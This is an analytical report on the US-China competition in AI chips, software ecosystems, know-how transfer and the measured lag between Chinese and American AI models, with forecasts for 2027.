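Published knowledge about AI hardware passes freely between the United States and China. Software is almost as easy to copy, but programmers can need years to make it run well on a different chip. Engineers take their skills with them when they change jobs. A factory's know-how moves least, because it is spread across thousands of people and little of it is written down. China is strongest in published research, so counts of papers make it look closer to the frontier than its factories are.

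### Papers and published designs

The International Solid-State Circuits Conference (ISSCC), the main conference on circuit design, accepted 279 of 1,029 papers for its February 2027 meeting, according to Newtalk's *2027國際固態電路研討會 台灣10篇論文入選* (2026).

| Authors from | Papers accepted for 2027 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| China, with Hong Kong and Macau | 124 | 44% |
| United States | 49 | 18% |
| South Korea | 45 | 16% |
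| Japan | 12 | 4% |
| Taiwan | 10 | 4% |

China's lead is growing. Chuang and Hsiao report in *China submits 96 papers to top chip design conference* that China had 96 papers the year before, nearly double the number from the United States or South Korea.

China leads mainly because its researchers submit many papers. DIGITIMES's *ISSCC 2027台灣10篇論文入選 NVIDIA高速LPU將引領風騷* (2026) reports 460 Chinese submissions. The committee accepted 27% of them if that figure includes Hong Kong and Macau, the same rate as for everyone else, and a smaller share if it doesn't. The papers also seem to be about as good as other countries'. SUSTech, a university in Shenzhen, reports that 24 of the 70 papers the committee highlighted, apparently at the 2026 conference, came from China, including eight from outside the mainland. China's share of the highlighted papers was therefore 34%, compared with 37% of all the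 papers.

A paper at this conference is better evidence than most because the authors must have made and measured the chip, but they need only a few working samples, while a customer needs millions. 李 (2026), in *华为、长鑫靠近先进存储核心地带，向三星、SK海力士发起挑战*, points out that a paper doesn't mean anyone can mass-produce the chip. Huawei will present four papers in 2027, including one on a custom form of HBM that bonds five wafers together. CXMT and SK Hynix will each present a memory chip with vertical transistors. But SK Hynix had half of the world's HBM revenue in the second quarter of 2026, while CXMT was struggling to get good yields on an older generation.

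Broader counts of papers depend heavily on what is classified as chip research. *The state of global chip research*, from ETO, a data project at Georgetown University, found that 34% of papers from 2018 to 2023 had Chinese authors and 15% had American ones. Among the most cited tenth of papers, the shares were 50% for China and 22% for the United States. ETO's current table, which covers 2019 to 2024, gives China 22% of all papers and the United States 13%, and each country 18% of the most cited papers.

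Those periods share five years, so the research can't have changed that much. The older data contained 160,852 Chinese papers, according to VIF's *Global Trends on Chip Design and Fabrication-Related Research*, and the current table contains 20,786. ETO must be counting a very different set of papers. In both versions, China publishes more papers and American papers get more citations on average. China's large lead in influential papers appears only in the older version.

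None of these counts includes patents or research that companies keep to themselves, and ETO warns that companies and armed forces may never write up some of their work. These omissions matter a great deal in chipmaking. ASML has 66 papers in the current table, fewer than the 98 from State Grid, a Chinese electricity company, and TSMC has three papers at the 2027 conference. The counts are a reasonable guide to how many trained chip researchers a country has, but a poor guide to whether it can manufacture what they design.

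### Engineers and stolen files

Chinese firms have gained some of the unwritten knowledge by hiring people who have it, which is usually legal. SMIC's best-known recruit is Liang Mong-song, a former research director at TSMC who moved to Samsung and then became SMIC's co-chief executive in 2017. Over the next five years, SMIC went from making 28-nanometre chips to making 7-nanometre ones. It is unclear how much Liang contributed to this, since SMIC also had ASML's DUV machines and a large engineering staff.

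The former ASML engineers in Shenzhen brought enough knowledge to build a prototype that produces EUV light, but by August 2026 the prototype hadn't made a chip. ASML's machines depend on suppliers of mirrors, lasers and other parts, and each supplier has its own know-how, which engineers hired from ASML don't bring with them.

Theft has mostly involved documents. These are the clearest cases:

- **Samsung to CXMT.** In February 2025 a Seoul court sentenced a former Samsung manager to seven years in prison for leaking Samsung's 18-nanometre DRAM process to CXMT.
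- **Micron to UMC.** Engineers who left Micron's Taiwanese subsidiary took DRAM secrets to UMC, a Taiwanese foundry that was developing memory chips for the Chinese firm Fujian Jinhua. UMC pleaded guilty in 2020 and paid a $60 million fine. An American judge acquitted Jinhua in 2024.
- **Google.** In January 2026 an American jury convicted a former Google engineer of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. The stolen files described Google's AI chips and the software that runs them in large clusters.

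CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* mentions that ASML accused a former employee in China of taking proprietary data in 2023. It also describes how Chinese courts have helped accused Chinese firms. After Micron accused Jinhua of theft, Jinhua sued Micron in its own home province for patent infringement, and the court there blocked sales of 26 Micron products. After the American toolmaker Veeco won a US order to stop a supplier from providing parts to its Chinese rival AMEC, AMEC won an injunction in the same province within weeks, before the court had heard Veeco's defence.

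Jinhua's later history suggests that documents are of little use without equipment. The United States put the company on the Entity List in 2018, American toolmakers withdrew their staff, and its plans for mass production stalled. CXMT was in a much better position to use Samsung's process because it had a working factory and engineers who could test each step. Court cases can't show how much knowledge has moved in total, because they leave out undetected theft and legal hiring, and the hiring may well matter more.

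### Why programmers stay with CUDA

An AI model runs as a long series of small programs called kernels, each of which does one job on the chip, such as multiplying two tables of numbers. Fast kernels are hard to write because the programmer has to decide which data to keep near the arithmetic units and how to fetch the next data while the chip is working on the last. CUDA comes with fast kernels for most common jobs, and popular AI programming tools such as PyTorch use them automatically. CSIS compares leaving CUDA to giving up a set of free answers to very hard problems. Programs written for CUDA also keep working on newer Nvidia chips, which gives customers who already have CUDA code a reason to buy Nvidia again.

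Nvidia had a head start of more than ten years over Huawei. According to Blablová and Rahman, developers often describe Huawei's CANN software as unstable, poorly documented and full of bugs. Even some of Huawei's staff found it hard to use in 2024. Huawei has sent teams of engineers to large customers such as Baidu, Tencent and iFlytek to convert their CUDA programs and keep them running, but it could hardly do this for thousands of small customers.

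Google's experience gives an idea of how long a switch takes. It designed its own AI chips and moved its researchers to new software for them. The change took two to three years to bring benefits, and Google kept supporting the old software well after that. Google had more money and more experienced programmers than almost any Chinese AI company has.

### DeepSeek on Huawei's chips

DeepSeek was better prepared than most to try programming Huawei's Ascend chips. Its engineers had written some code for its V3 model in PTX, a language one level below CUDA that gives finer control over an Nvidia chip. PTX doesn't run on Ascend chips, but people who can program at that level can learn to do it on another chip.

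DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips, and Huawei sent engineers to help. According to Epoch AI, they couldn't complete a training run, and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia chips.

Training an AI model demands more from chips than inference, which is the running of a finished model. Thousands of chips have to work in step for weeks during training, and one failure can stop them all. If a group of chips fails during inference, the company can send a user's question to another group. So ByteDance and Tencent have planned to use Huawei's chips for inference and save their Nvidia chips for training.

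In June 2026 a Huawei-led team reported some progress on training. It used 1,000 Ascend 910C chips to post-train DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model, according to a Shenzhen government account cited in *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model* (James, 2026). Post-training adjusts a model after pre-training, a much larger run in which the model gains most of its knowledge. The team adjusted all of the parameters, which is more demanding than changing a few. But on paper its cluster had little more than a third of the arithmetic speed of the one DeepSeek used to train V3 in 2024. *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China's AI self-reliance* (Feng, 2026) still described Chinese chipmakers as struggling with training.

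Inference has gone much better. On 30 September, DeepSeek released Ascend support for six public software projects. Five are its own, and the sixth is TileLang, another group's language for writing kernels. A programmer describes a calculation in terms of blocks of data, and TileLang's compiler turns the description into instructions for a particular chip. If enough developers wrote their kernels this way, they could move between Nvidia and Huawei with less rewriting. They would still have to tune their code for each chip, and Huawei makes this harder by selling the Ascend 950 in many variants, with different numbers of cores and amounts of fast memory.

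On 1 December DeepSeek published DeepInfer, the code it uses to serve its V4.1 Flash model on Huawei's Ascend 950 chips. TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) gives figures from two hours of real use. The average request contained about 98,000 tokens, the typical user waited 277 milliseconds for the first word, and the model then wrote about 138 tokens a second.

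This fast service shows that Ascend chips can handle a commercial load. It isn't evidence that they do so cheaply, because a company can speed up each answer by using more chips. The short wait also depended on caching, since the system had already processed most of the text in these requests and could reuse the results.

The next test is pre-training. TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans to train V5 model on Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) attributes the report of this plan to a Chinese newspaper, which cited several people in the industry. Li (2026), in *DeepSeek V5 reportedly targets Huawei Ascend 950 training in 2027*, adds that the Ascend 950 would be the main training chip. If DeepSeek completes a full run on it, the R2 failure will look like an early problem that Huawei fixed. If DeepSeek returns to Nvidia, the split between training and inference is probably more lasting.

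### How Chinese labs could improve CANN

Demanding customers have helped Nvidia improve its software, and Epoch AI thinks Chinese labs could do the same for Huawei. The labs are short of chips, so they have a strong reason to get as much as possible out of each one, and export controls push more of their work onto Huawei's Ascend chips. Huawei would learn from them where its software is slow and what future models will need, early enough to change its next chip. Chinese labs may also tell Huawei more about their models than American labs tell Nvidia, since they already publish so much.

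Shan and Patel (2026), in *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis*, describe a trade between the two companies. Huawei needs a leading AI lab to prove its chips, and DeepSeek, which has leading models, needs more computing power than it can buy. They call Huawei's software, CANN, already mature and expect DeepSeek to rely mainly on it by 2028 or even 2027. Epoch AI, however, considers CANN years behind Nvidia's CUDA and notes that Chinese labs still choose Nvidia when they can.

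Both descriptions can be true of different users. DeepSeek can write its own kernels and has help from Huawei's engineers, so CANN's gaps matter less to it than to a start-up that wants its existing program to run. Smaller users can reuse some of DeepSeek's work through DeepInfer. Chu (2026) explains in *Domestic computing shares rise as DeepSeek open-sources inference code*, an article in the state-run Global Times, that most inference software was designed around CUDA and that Huawei had to adapt to it at great expense. A company that wants to run a DeepSeek model can now start from code that already works on Ascend, though a company with an unusual model of its own will benefit less.

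### What American firms learn from Chinese ones

DeepInfer also runs on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, and its licence lets anyone use it commercially. An American cloud company can therefore use it to serve DeepSeek's models on better hardware than DeepSeek has.

DeepSeek was just as open about its earlier methods, which it published in detail. To cope with the H800's slow links, it limited each token in its V3 model to experts on at most four servers. It also set aside 20 of the 132 cores on each chip to manage the traffic, so that the other cores could keep calculating while data moved. CSIS reports that American university researchers reproduced some of the results in the V3 and R1 papers, and that American AI firms were soon adapting DeepSeek's techniques. The firms had already discovered some of these techniques independently but hadn't disclosed them.

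Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026) found in *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* that after the 2022 export controls, Chinese research shifted towards topics that save hardware, such as compressing models and making inference cheaper. They also counted how often developers "forked" public AI projects, or made their own copies to modify. Around major American policy announcements, forks rose by 0.143 a week per Chinese project, or about one extra fork every seven weeks, and by 0.012 a week per American project.

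The timing fits the idea that controls pushed Chinese developers towards open and efficient software, but doesn't prove it. Chinese AI was growing quickly for other reasons, and Beijing was already encouraging open-source software before the controls. CSIS adds that every leading AI company, including the American ones, was trying to save computing power anyway.

Jin and colleagues found that American researchers now use Chinese open models about as often as Chinese researchers do. Researchers at American companies use them too, but American patents hardly ever mention them. Jin and colleagues suspect that lawyers and compliance rules discourage companies from naming a Chinese model in a patent, so patents probably understate how much American firms have learned. Chinese developers also use many American open models, and anyone can download vLLM, a program from Berkeley that makes inference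 two to four times as productive on the same chips.

### Who gains more when a method is public?

CSIS argues that the side with more computing power benefits more from shared research. Suppose that American firms have six units of compute and Chinese firms have one, the ratio Rhodium Group projected for 2027, and that a new method doubles what each chip can do. The ratio stays at six to one, but the gap grows from five units to the equivalent of ten. American firms can use their extra capacity to train larger models and serve more users. They can also copy the methods in DeepSeek's papers more easily than DeepSeek can build data centres like theirs.

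A new method can help the follower because some goals require a fixed amount of compute. If training a model good enough for some military use takes 2 units, a leader with 6 units could do it already, but a follower with 1 unit could do it only after the method doubles its effective compute. The follower keeps this ability even if the leader gains too.

Publication most helps people who didn't already know the method. CSIS cites an estimate that better algorithms make AI about three times as efficient each year. At that rate, a method that halves the compute needed equals seven or eight months of normal progress (ln 2 / ln 3 = 0.63 years). Alibaba or Moonshot may gain all of that progress when the method is published, while an American lab that had already found it in secret gains nothing.

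The answer also depends on which shortage a method relieves. DeepSeek's methods for slow links did more for owners of H800s than for owners of H100s, which have faster links. Methods that save memory bandwidth are less favourable to Huawei than one might expect. A chip's speed can't exceed either of two limits:

speed = the smaller of (peak arithmetic) and (memory bandwidth × operations per byte)

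Suppose a task does 300 operations for each byte it fetches from memory, and a method halves the number of bytes. The table shows the resulting speeds in 8-bit petaflops, calculated from the chips' rated specifications.

| Chip | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Huawei Ascend 950PR | 0.48 | 0.96 |
| Huawei Ascend 950DT | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Nvidia B300 | 2.4 | 4.8 |

The 950DT gets no faster, because it was already doing arithmetic as fast as it can. The B300 has much more unused arithmetic capacity, so its advantage over the 950DT doubles. On a task with only 100 operations per byte, which is closer to writing an answer word by word, all three chips would double their speed and the ratios between them wouldn't change.

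But the ratios leave out Huawei's gain in chip supply. After the change, the 950PR is almost as fast as the 950DT, and it doesn't need HBM. Huawei expects to make more than twice as many 950PRs as 950DTs in 2026, and could make even more without waiting for CXMT. Epoch AI makes a similar point about future methods that reduce the need for memory bandwidth, and adds that they would also ease Nvidia's memory shortage.

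Cheaper AI doesn't seem to reduce demand for the leader's chips. When DeepSeek's R1 appeared in January 2025, Nvidia lost more than $600 billion in market value in a day because investors feared that companies would need fewer chips. The price of renting an H100 from Amazon then rose, because customers wanted to run DeepSeek's models. Microsoft, Google, Meta and Amazon announced plans to spend nearly 50% more on data centres and AI chips that year. They would probably have spent much of it anyway, but they clearly didn't treat a more efficient method as a reason to buy less hardware.

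## What does the compute gap do to Chinese AI models?

In late 2026, the best Chinese AI models trail the best American ones by three to eight months, depending on the test, even though Nvidia makes about 25 times as much computing power as Huawei. The lag is short partly because Chinese companies use many American chips and partly because they learn from American models. Since September, American companies and the US government have been restricting both, so the lag may grow in 2027.

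### How researchers measure the lag

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) provides the newest measurement, dated 3 December. It compares open models, whose weights anyone can download, with closed models, whose weights the developer keeps private. For a given open model, it finds the first publicly available closed model that scored at least as high on a common index. The leading open model on that date was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese start-up Moonshot, with 337 points. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier, and its successor, Fable 5.2, led the index with 368.

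The lag was only 64 days when Moonshot released the weights on 4 November. It grows by a day every day until a better open model comes out, so figures from release day show the lag at its smallest. If a new leader appeared every 100 days, each 64 days behind on release, the lag would average 114 days. American labs may also have reached the same scores earlier with models they hadn't released.

Other researchers use different tests. Epoch AI combines dozens of benchmarks into one index. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) estimates the difficulty of each task and the ability of each model. Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* reports one of its results. The newsletter Import AI (2026) cites the UK AI Security Institute's (AISI) tests of models' hacking skills.

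Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compares the length of the tasks that models can complete, measured by how long they take a person. Closed models can handle tasks 1.74 times as long as open ones can, and they double that length every 5.5 months, so:

lag = 5.5 × log₂(1.74) ≈ 4.4 months

| Comparison | Lag | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro and closed models, December 2026 | 3 months | Raschka |
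| Open and closed models since January 2026 | 4 months on average | Epoch AI |
| Open and closed models by task length, September 2026 | 4.4 months | Mozilla |
| GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro on hacking tests, 2026 | 4–7 months | Import AI |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro and American models, April 2026 | 8 months | Digital Watch |
| Chinese and American models since 2023 | 7 months on average, from 4 to 14 | Epoch AI |

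Most of the leading open models are Chinese, but a comparison of open and closed models leaves out any that Chinese companies keep closed. The measured lag also depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?* found a lag of 4–6 months on public benchmarks and 8–10 months on private ones, whose questions developers can't see. Developers may train for the public tests, knowingly or not, so the shortest lags in the table are probably too short.

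The gap looks even smaller as a percentage. Bloomberg Intelligence put it at 6% in June 2026, according to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026), and China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put it at about 3% in October. These percentages are harder to interpret than the lag in months, because a model that scores 95% on a test makes two and a half times as many mistakes as one that scores 98%.

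### How much do American chips explain?

If chips were all that mattered, the lag should be longer. The world's computing capacity recently grew 2.6-fold in a year, and CSIS cites an estimate that better algorithms make AI three times as efficient each year. Together, these let a typical lab do about 7.8 times as much each year (2.6 × 3). A lab with less compute would reach the leader's present level after this many years:

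lag = ln(compute ratio) / ln(7.8)

A 25-fold shortage gives a lag of 19 months. But Chinese companies own many American chips and rent more abroad, so the United States has only about five times as much compute as they do, which gives a lag of about nine months. By this estimate, access to foreign chips removes about half of the expected lag and leaves up to six months to be attributed to other causes. The calculation is crude because it uses national totals, while a model's quality depends on how much compute one lab uses to build it.

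Moonshot, for example, has relied heavily on this access. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, summarises reporting by The Information that the company got the vast majority of its Nvidia computing power from data centres outside China. Those chips were vital to training Kimi K3, the model before K3.1 Pro.

### Do better methods make up the difference?

Chinese labs also get more out of each chip. A model's attention mechanism compares each token in a text with all the earlier ones, so doubling the length of the text roughly quadruples the number of comparisons. DeepSeek's sparse attention selects the most relevant earlier tokens and compares each new token only with those. If a token has 50,000 others before it, selecting 2,000 of them cuts the comparisons 25-fold, though the selection also takes some computation.

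According to *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* (Chan, 2026), Z.ai has adopted DeepSeek's approach, and Moonshot has its own method for texts of up to a million tokens. Brendan Burke, an analyst quoted in *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US* (Osmonbekov, 2026), thinks Chinese labs found such shortcuts because they couldn't solve the problem with more chips, as American labs did at first.

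These methods clearly make Chinese models cheaper to run. They probably explain less of the short lag, because Chinese labs publish many of them and American labs can use them too.

Chinese labs also save compute by following. Once an American lab has shown that a kind of training works, they can skip many of the experiments that failed. This fits Epoch AI's finding that every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American. Chinese labs have repeatedly come close without taking the lead, as Krugman's model would predict for an imitator.

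American followers have come close too. Meta's Llama 3.1 was 71 days behind the leading closed model when it came out in 2024. Amazon's open model Ergo, released on 1 December 2026, was 175 days behind. Amazon has far more chips than Moonshot, but its model is about three months behind Moonshot's. Evidently a company can get within half a year of the frontier without leading it, and having plenty of chips isn't enough to close the remaining gap. Nobody has measured how much of the followers' progress comes from knowing what works and how much from copying the leader's answers.

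### Training on the leader's answers

Copying answers in this way is called distillation. A lab sends many prompts to a stronger model and trains its own model on the responses. The lab gets some of the benefit of the leader's expensive training for the price of a subscription.

In September 2026 the FBI and two other US agencies accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and four other Chinese companies of doing this on a large scale since 2024. The agencies said the companies had bought subscriptions in bulk, and that distillation had let DeepSeek understate its reported training cost of $5.6 million. China's foreign ministry called the accusations "groundless". Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had already described similar campaigns, though all three compete with the companies they accuse. Chan testified to Congress about the problem in April and takes it seriously. But he argues that distillation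 can improve a model only so far, and that Chinese labs have also made real discoveries.

Kimi K3's test results offer some indirect evidence. It was 95 days behind on the general index but did much worse at hacking. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a test in which models tried to exploit 41 flaws in the software that runs web programs in the Chrome browser. The best American models gained full control in 20 cases on average, and Kimi K3 in none. In an attack on a simulated company network, Kimi K3 got through 17 of the 32 steps on average, and the best American models 28.5.

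The Decoder sees this as support for the accusations. A distilled model could well have this profile, because safeguards on the public versions of American models limit what those models output about hacking, which leaves less to copy. But Moonshot may instead have trained Kimi K3 less on these skills, by choice or for lack of compute.

According to Parekh's summary, DeepSeek's researchers estimated in internal discussions in October that the lag was about three to six months and could widen to nine if American companies stopped distillation completely. In Gan's model, the lag settles at a size inversely proportional to the follower's rate of learning from the leader. If nothing else changed, a rise from six months to nine would mean that this rate had fallen by a third, and a rise from three to nine would mean a fall of two-thirds. Distillation would therefore account for between a third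 and two-thirds of what Chinese labs learn from American ones. The researchers' estimate is only an informed guess, but it wasn't meant to persuade the public.

### Where the shortage hurts

**The largest training runs** need thousands of good chips in one place, and Chinese companies have complained most about these runs since the remote-access rule of November 2026. Tencent's Martin Lau warned of delays to the company's next models and told investors that everyone in China now has less advanced compute, regardless of when they started leasing or building abroad. Moonshot has cancelled a planned $150 million deal for Blackwell chips in Indonesia.

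Alibaba was more guarded, saying it was still assessing the consequences. Its capital spending rose by 60% to $7.6 billion in the quarter to September, according to ABC News, so it can pay for more chips if it can find them. That is still much less than Microsoft's AI spending, which averaged about $20 billion a quarter in 2025. Chinese start-ups have even less money. Chan names both capital and export controls among their main constraints, so looser controls wouldn't remove the whole gap.

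**Experiments** suffer too, because a lab has to test many ideas on a small scale before it commits to a large run. Outsiders can't tell which experiments a lab skipped for lack of compute, so the evidence is mostly anecdotal. One researcher at a leading Chinese company told The Information that he and many colleagues were considering leaving AI training. If the shortage does reduce experiments, Chinese labs will make fewer discoveries of their own and depend more on American ones.

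**Serving users** takes compute that a lab could otherwise use for training. More than 700 million people in China had used generative AI by the end of June 2026, according to an official estimate reported in *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives* (Tao, 2026). ChinaTalk's count of Chinese firms' compute, mostly from the end of 2025, comes to about one H100 for every 250 of these people, before subtracting any compute used for training. Huawei's chips are better suited to serving users than to training, so domestic production should relieve this shortage first.

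According to SemiAnalysis, as reported in AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), the new rule may also lead Chinese labs to train models at home and serve users from data centres abroad, where it restricts training more than everyday use.

### Will the lag widen in 2027?

Several forecasts suggest the gap could persist or widen. DeepSeek's researchers estimated the effect of losing distillation alone at nine months. CNBC, cited by Tao, reported that limits on chips and distillation together could widen the gap through 2027. Xiang Ligang, a Chinese telecoms expert, told the state-run Global Times that the gap "could persist for quite some time" because large training clusters are expensive.

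Losing chips could add about as much to the lag as losing distillation. Rhodium Group projected that strict enforcement would double the American compute advantage, which by the formula above would add about four months to the lag (ln 2 / ln 7.8 = 0.34 years). Rhodium Group also modelled a deal that would let Chinese firms rent chips from American cloud companies. Under that deal, the advantage would peak at sevenfold in 2027 and fall to threefold or fivefold by 2030. A fall from sevenfold to threefold would shorten the lag by about five months.

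Recent measurements, however, suggest that the lag is shrinking. AISI found that the lag in hacking skills fell from 6–10 months through most of 2025 to 4–7 months in 2026, and Moonshot's lag on release day fell from 95 days for Kimi K3 to 64 for K3.1 Pro. But both Kimi models came out before the November rule, and excitement about a single release can mislead. After an earlier Chinese model, GLM-5, caused similar excitement, the newsletter Interconnects argued that the gap remained steady at about six months.

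People also disagree about how much a few months matter. Anthropic and many supporters of strict controls expect AI systems to build their own successors soon, which could turn a short lead into a decisive one. Jensen Huang and others expect more ordinary progress. In their view, a Chinese lab nine months behind still has a useful product.

### Cheap models that anyone can download

On the more optimistic view of China's position, scarce compute has pushed its labs towards models that are good enough, cheap and open. One plausible reason is that a lab without enough compute to serve the whole world can publish its weights and let users run the model on their own chips. Jin and colleagues add that developers place more value on a model they can run and modify themselves when they might lose access to foreign ones. They note that Z.ai and Moonshot both moved to more open strategies.

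Chinese models have spread. Chan told Congress that they had overtaken American ones in total downloads on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, and that Airbnb's customer service relied heavily on Alibaba's Qwen. The measurement company Larridin told Osmonbekov that Chinese models handle about 75% of engineering tasks reasonably well, at a fifth of the cost of American ones, in the work it tracks. An investor quoted in Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) expects open models to eventually handle 95% of companies' queries.

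The link between chip scarcity and open models is less certain. Beijing promoted open-source software before the chip controls, and companies with plenty of chips publish models too. Lambert (2026) discusses recent open models from Amazon, Nvidia and the American start-up Thinking Machines in *Podcast #21*. Alibaba, one of the Chinese companies with the most money for chips, launched its flagship Qwen4-Max in November without releasing the weights, according to Bloomberg. That fits the idea that labs open their models when they lack the chips to serve them, but Alibaba may have withheld the weights just to earn revenue.

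Beijing could also end the strategy. Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China’s AI Export Controls* describes talks since June 2026 about limiting foreign access to China's most advanced models. Officials haven't decided anything, and the options range from light registration to keeping the most capable future models in China.

### What would settle the question?

Both views could turn out to be right, because one is about the best models and the other is about the most widely used ones. The forecast of a wider lag can first be tested properly when Chinese labs release models trained after the new restrictions. The rule's grace period for existing data centres runs until mid-February 2027, so the full effect on models may not show before mid-2027. A lag of nine months on private tests would support the forecast, while three or four months would suggest that Chinese labs needed American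 chips and answers less than DeepSeek's researchers thought.

Comparing Chinese models with American open models could help separate the causes. Amazon can buy all the chips it can afford, but defences against distillation should affect anyone who tries to copy a closed model. If Chinese models fall behind American open ones, the chip shortage is the more likely cause. If Chinese and American open models both fall further behind the closed ones, the cause is more likely to be those defences or faster progress at the leading labs.

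Usage matters more to the optimistic view than test scores do. Chinese models have led this year in tokens processed on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models. If they keep that position while the lag grows to nine months, most users evidently don't need the best model. If customers leave, then cheap Chinese models were attractive partly because they were close to the frontier, and the chip shortage will reduce their usage as well as their test scores.
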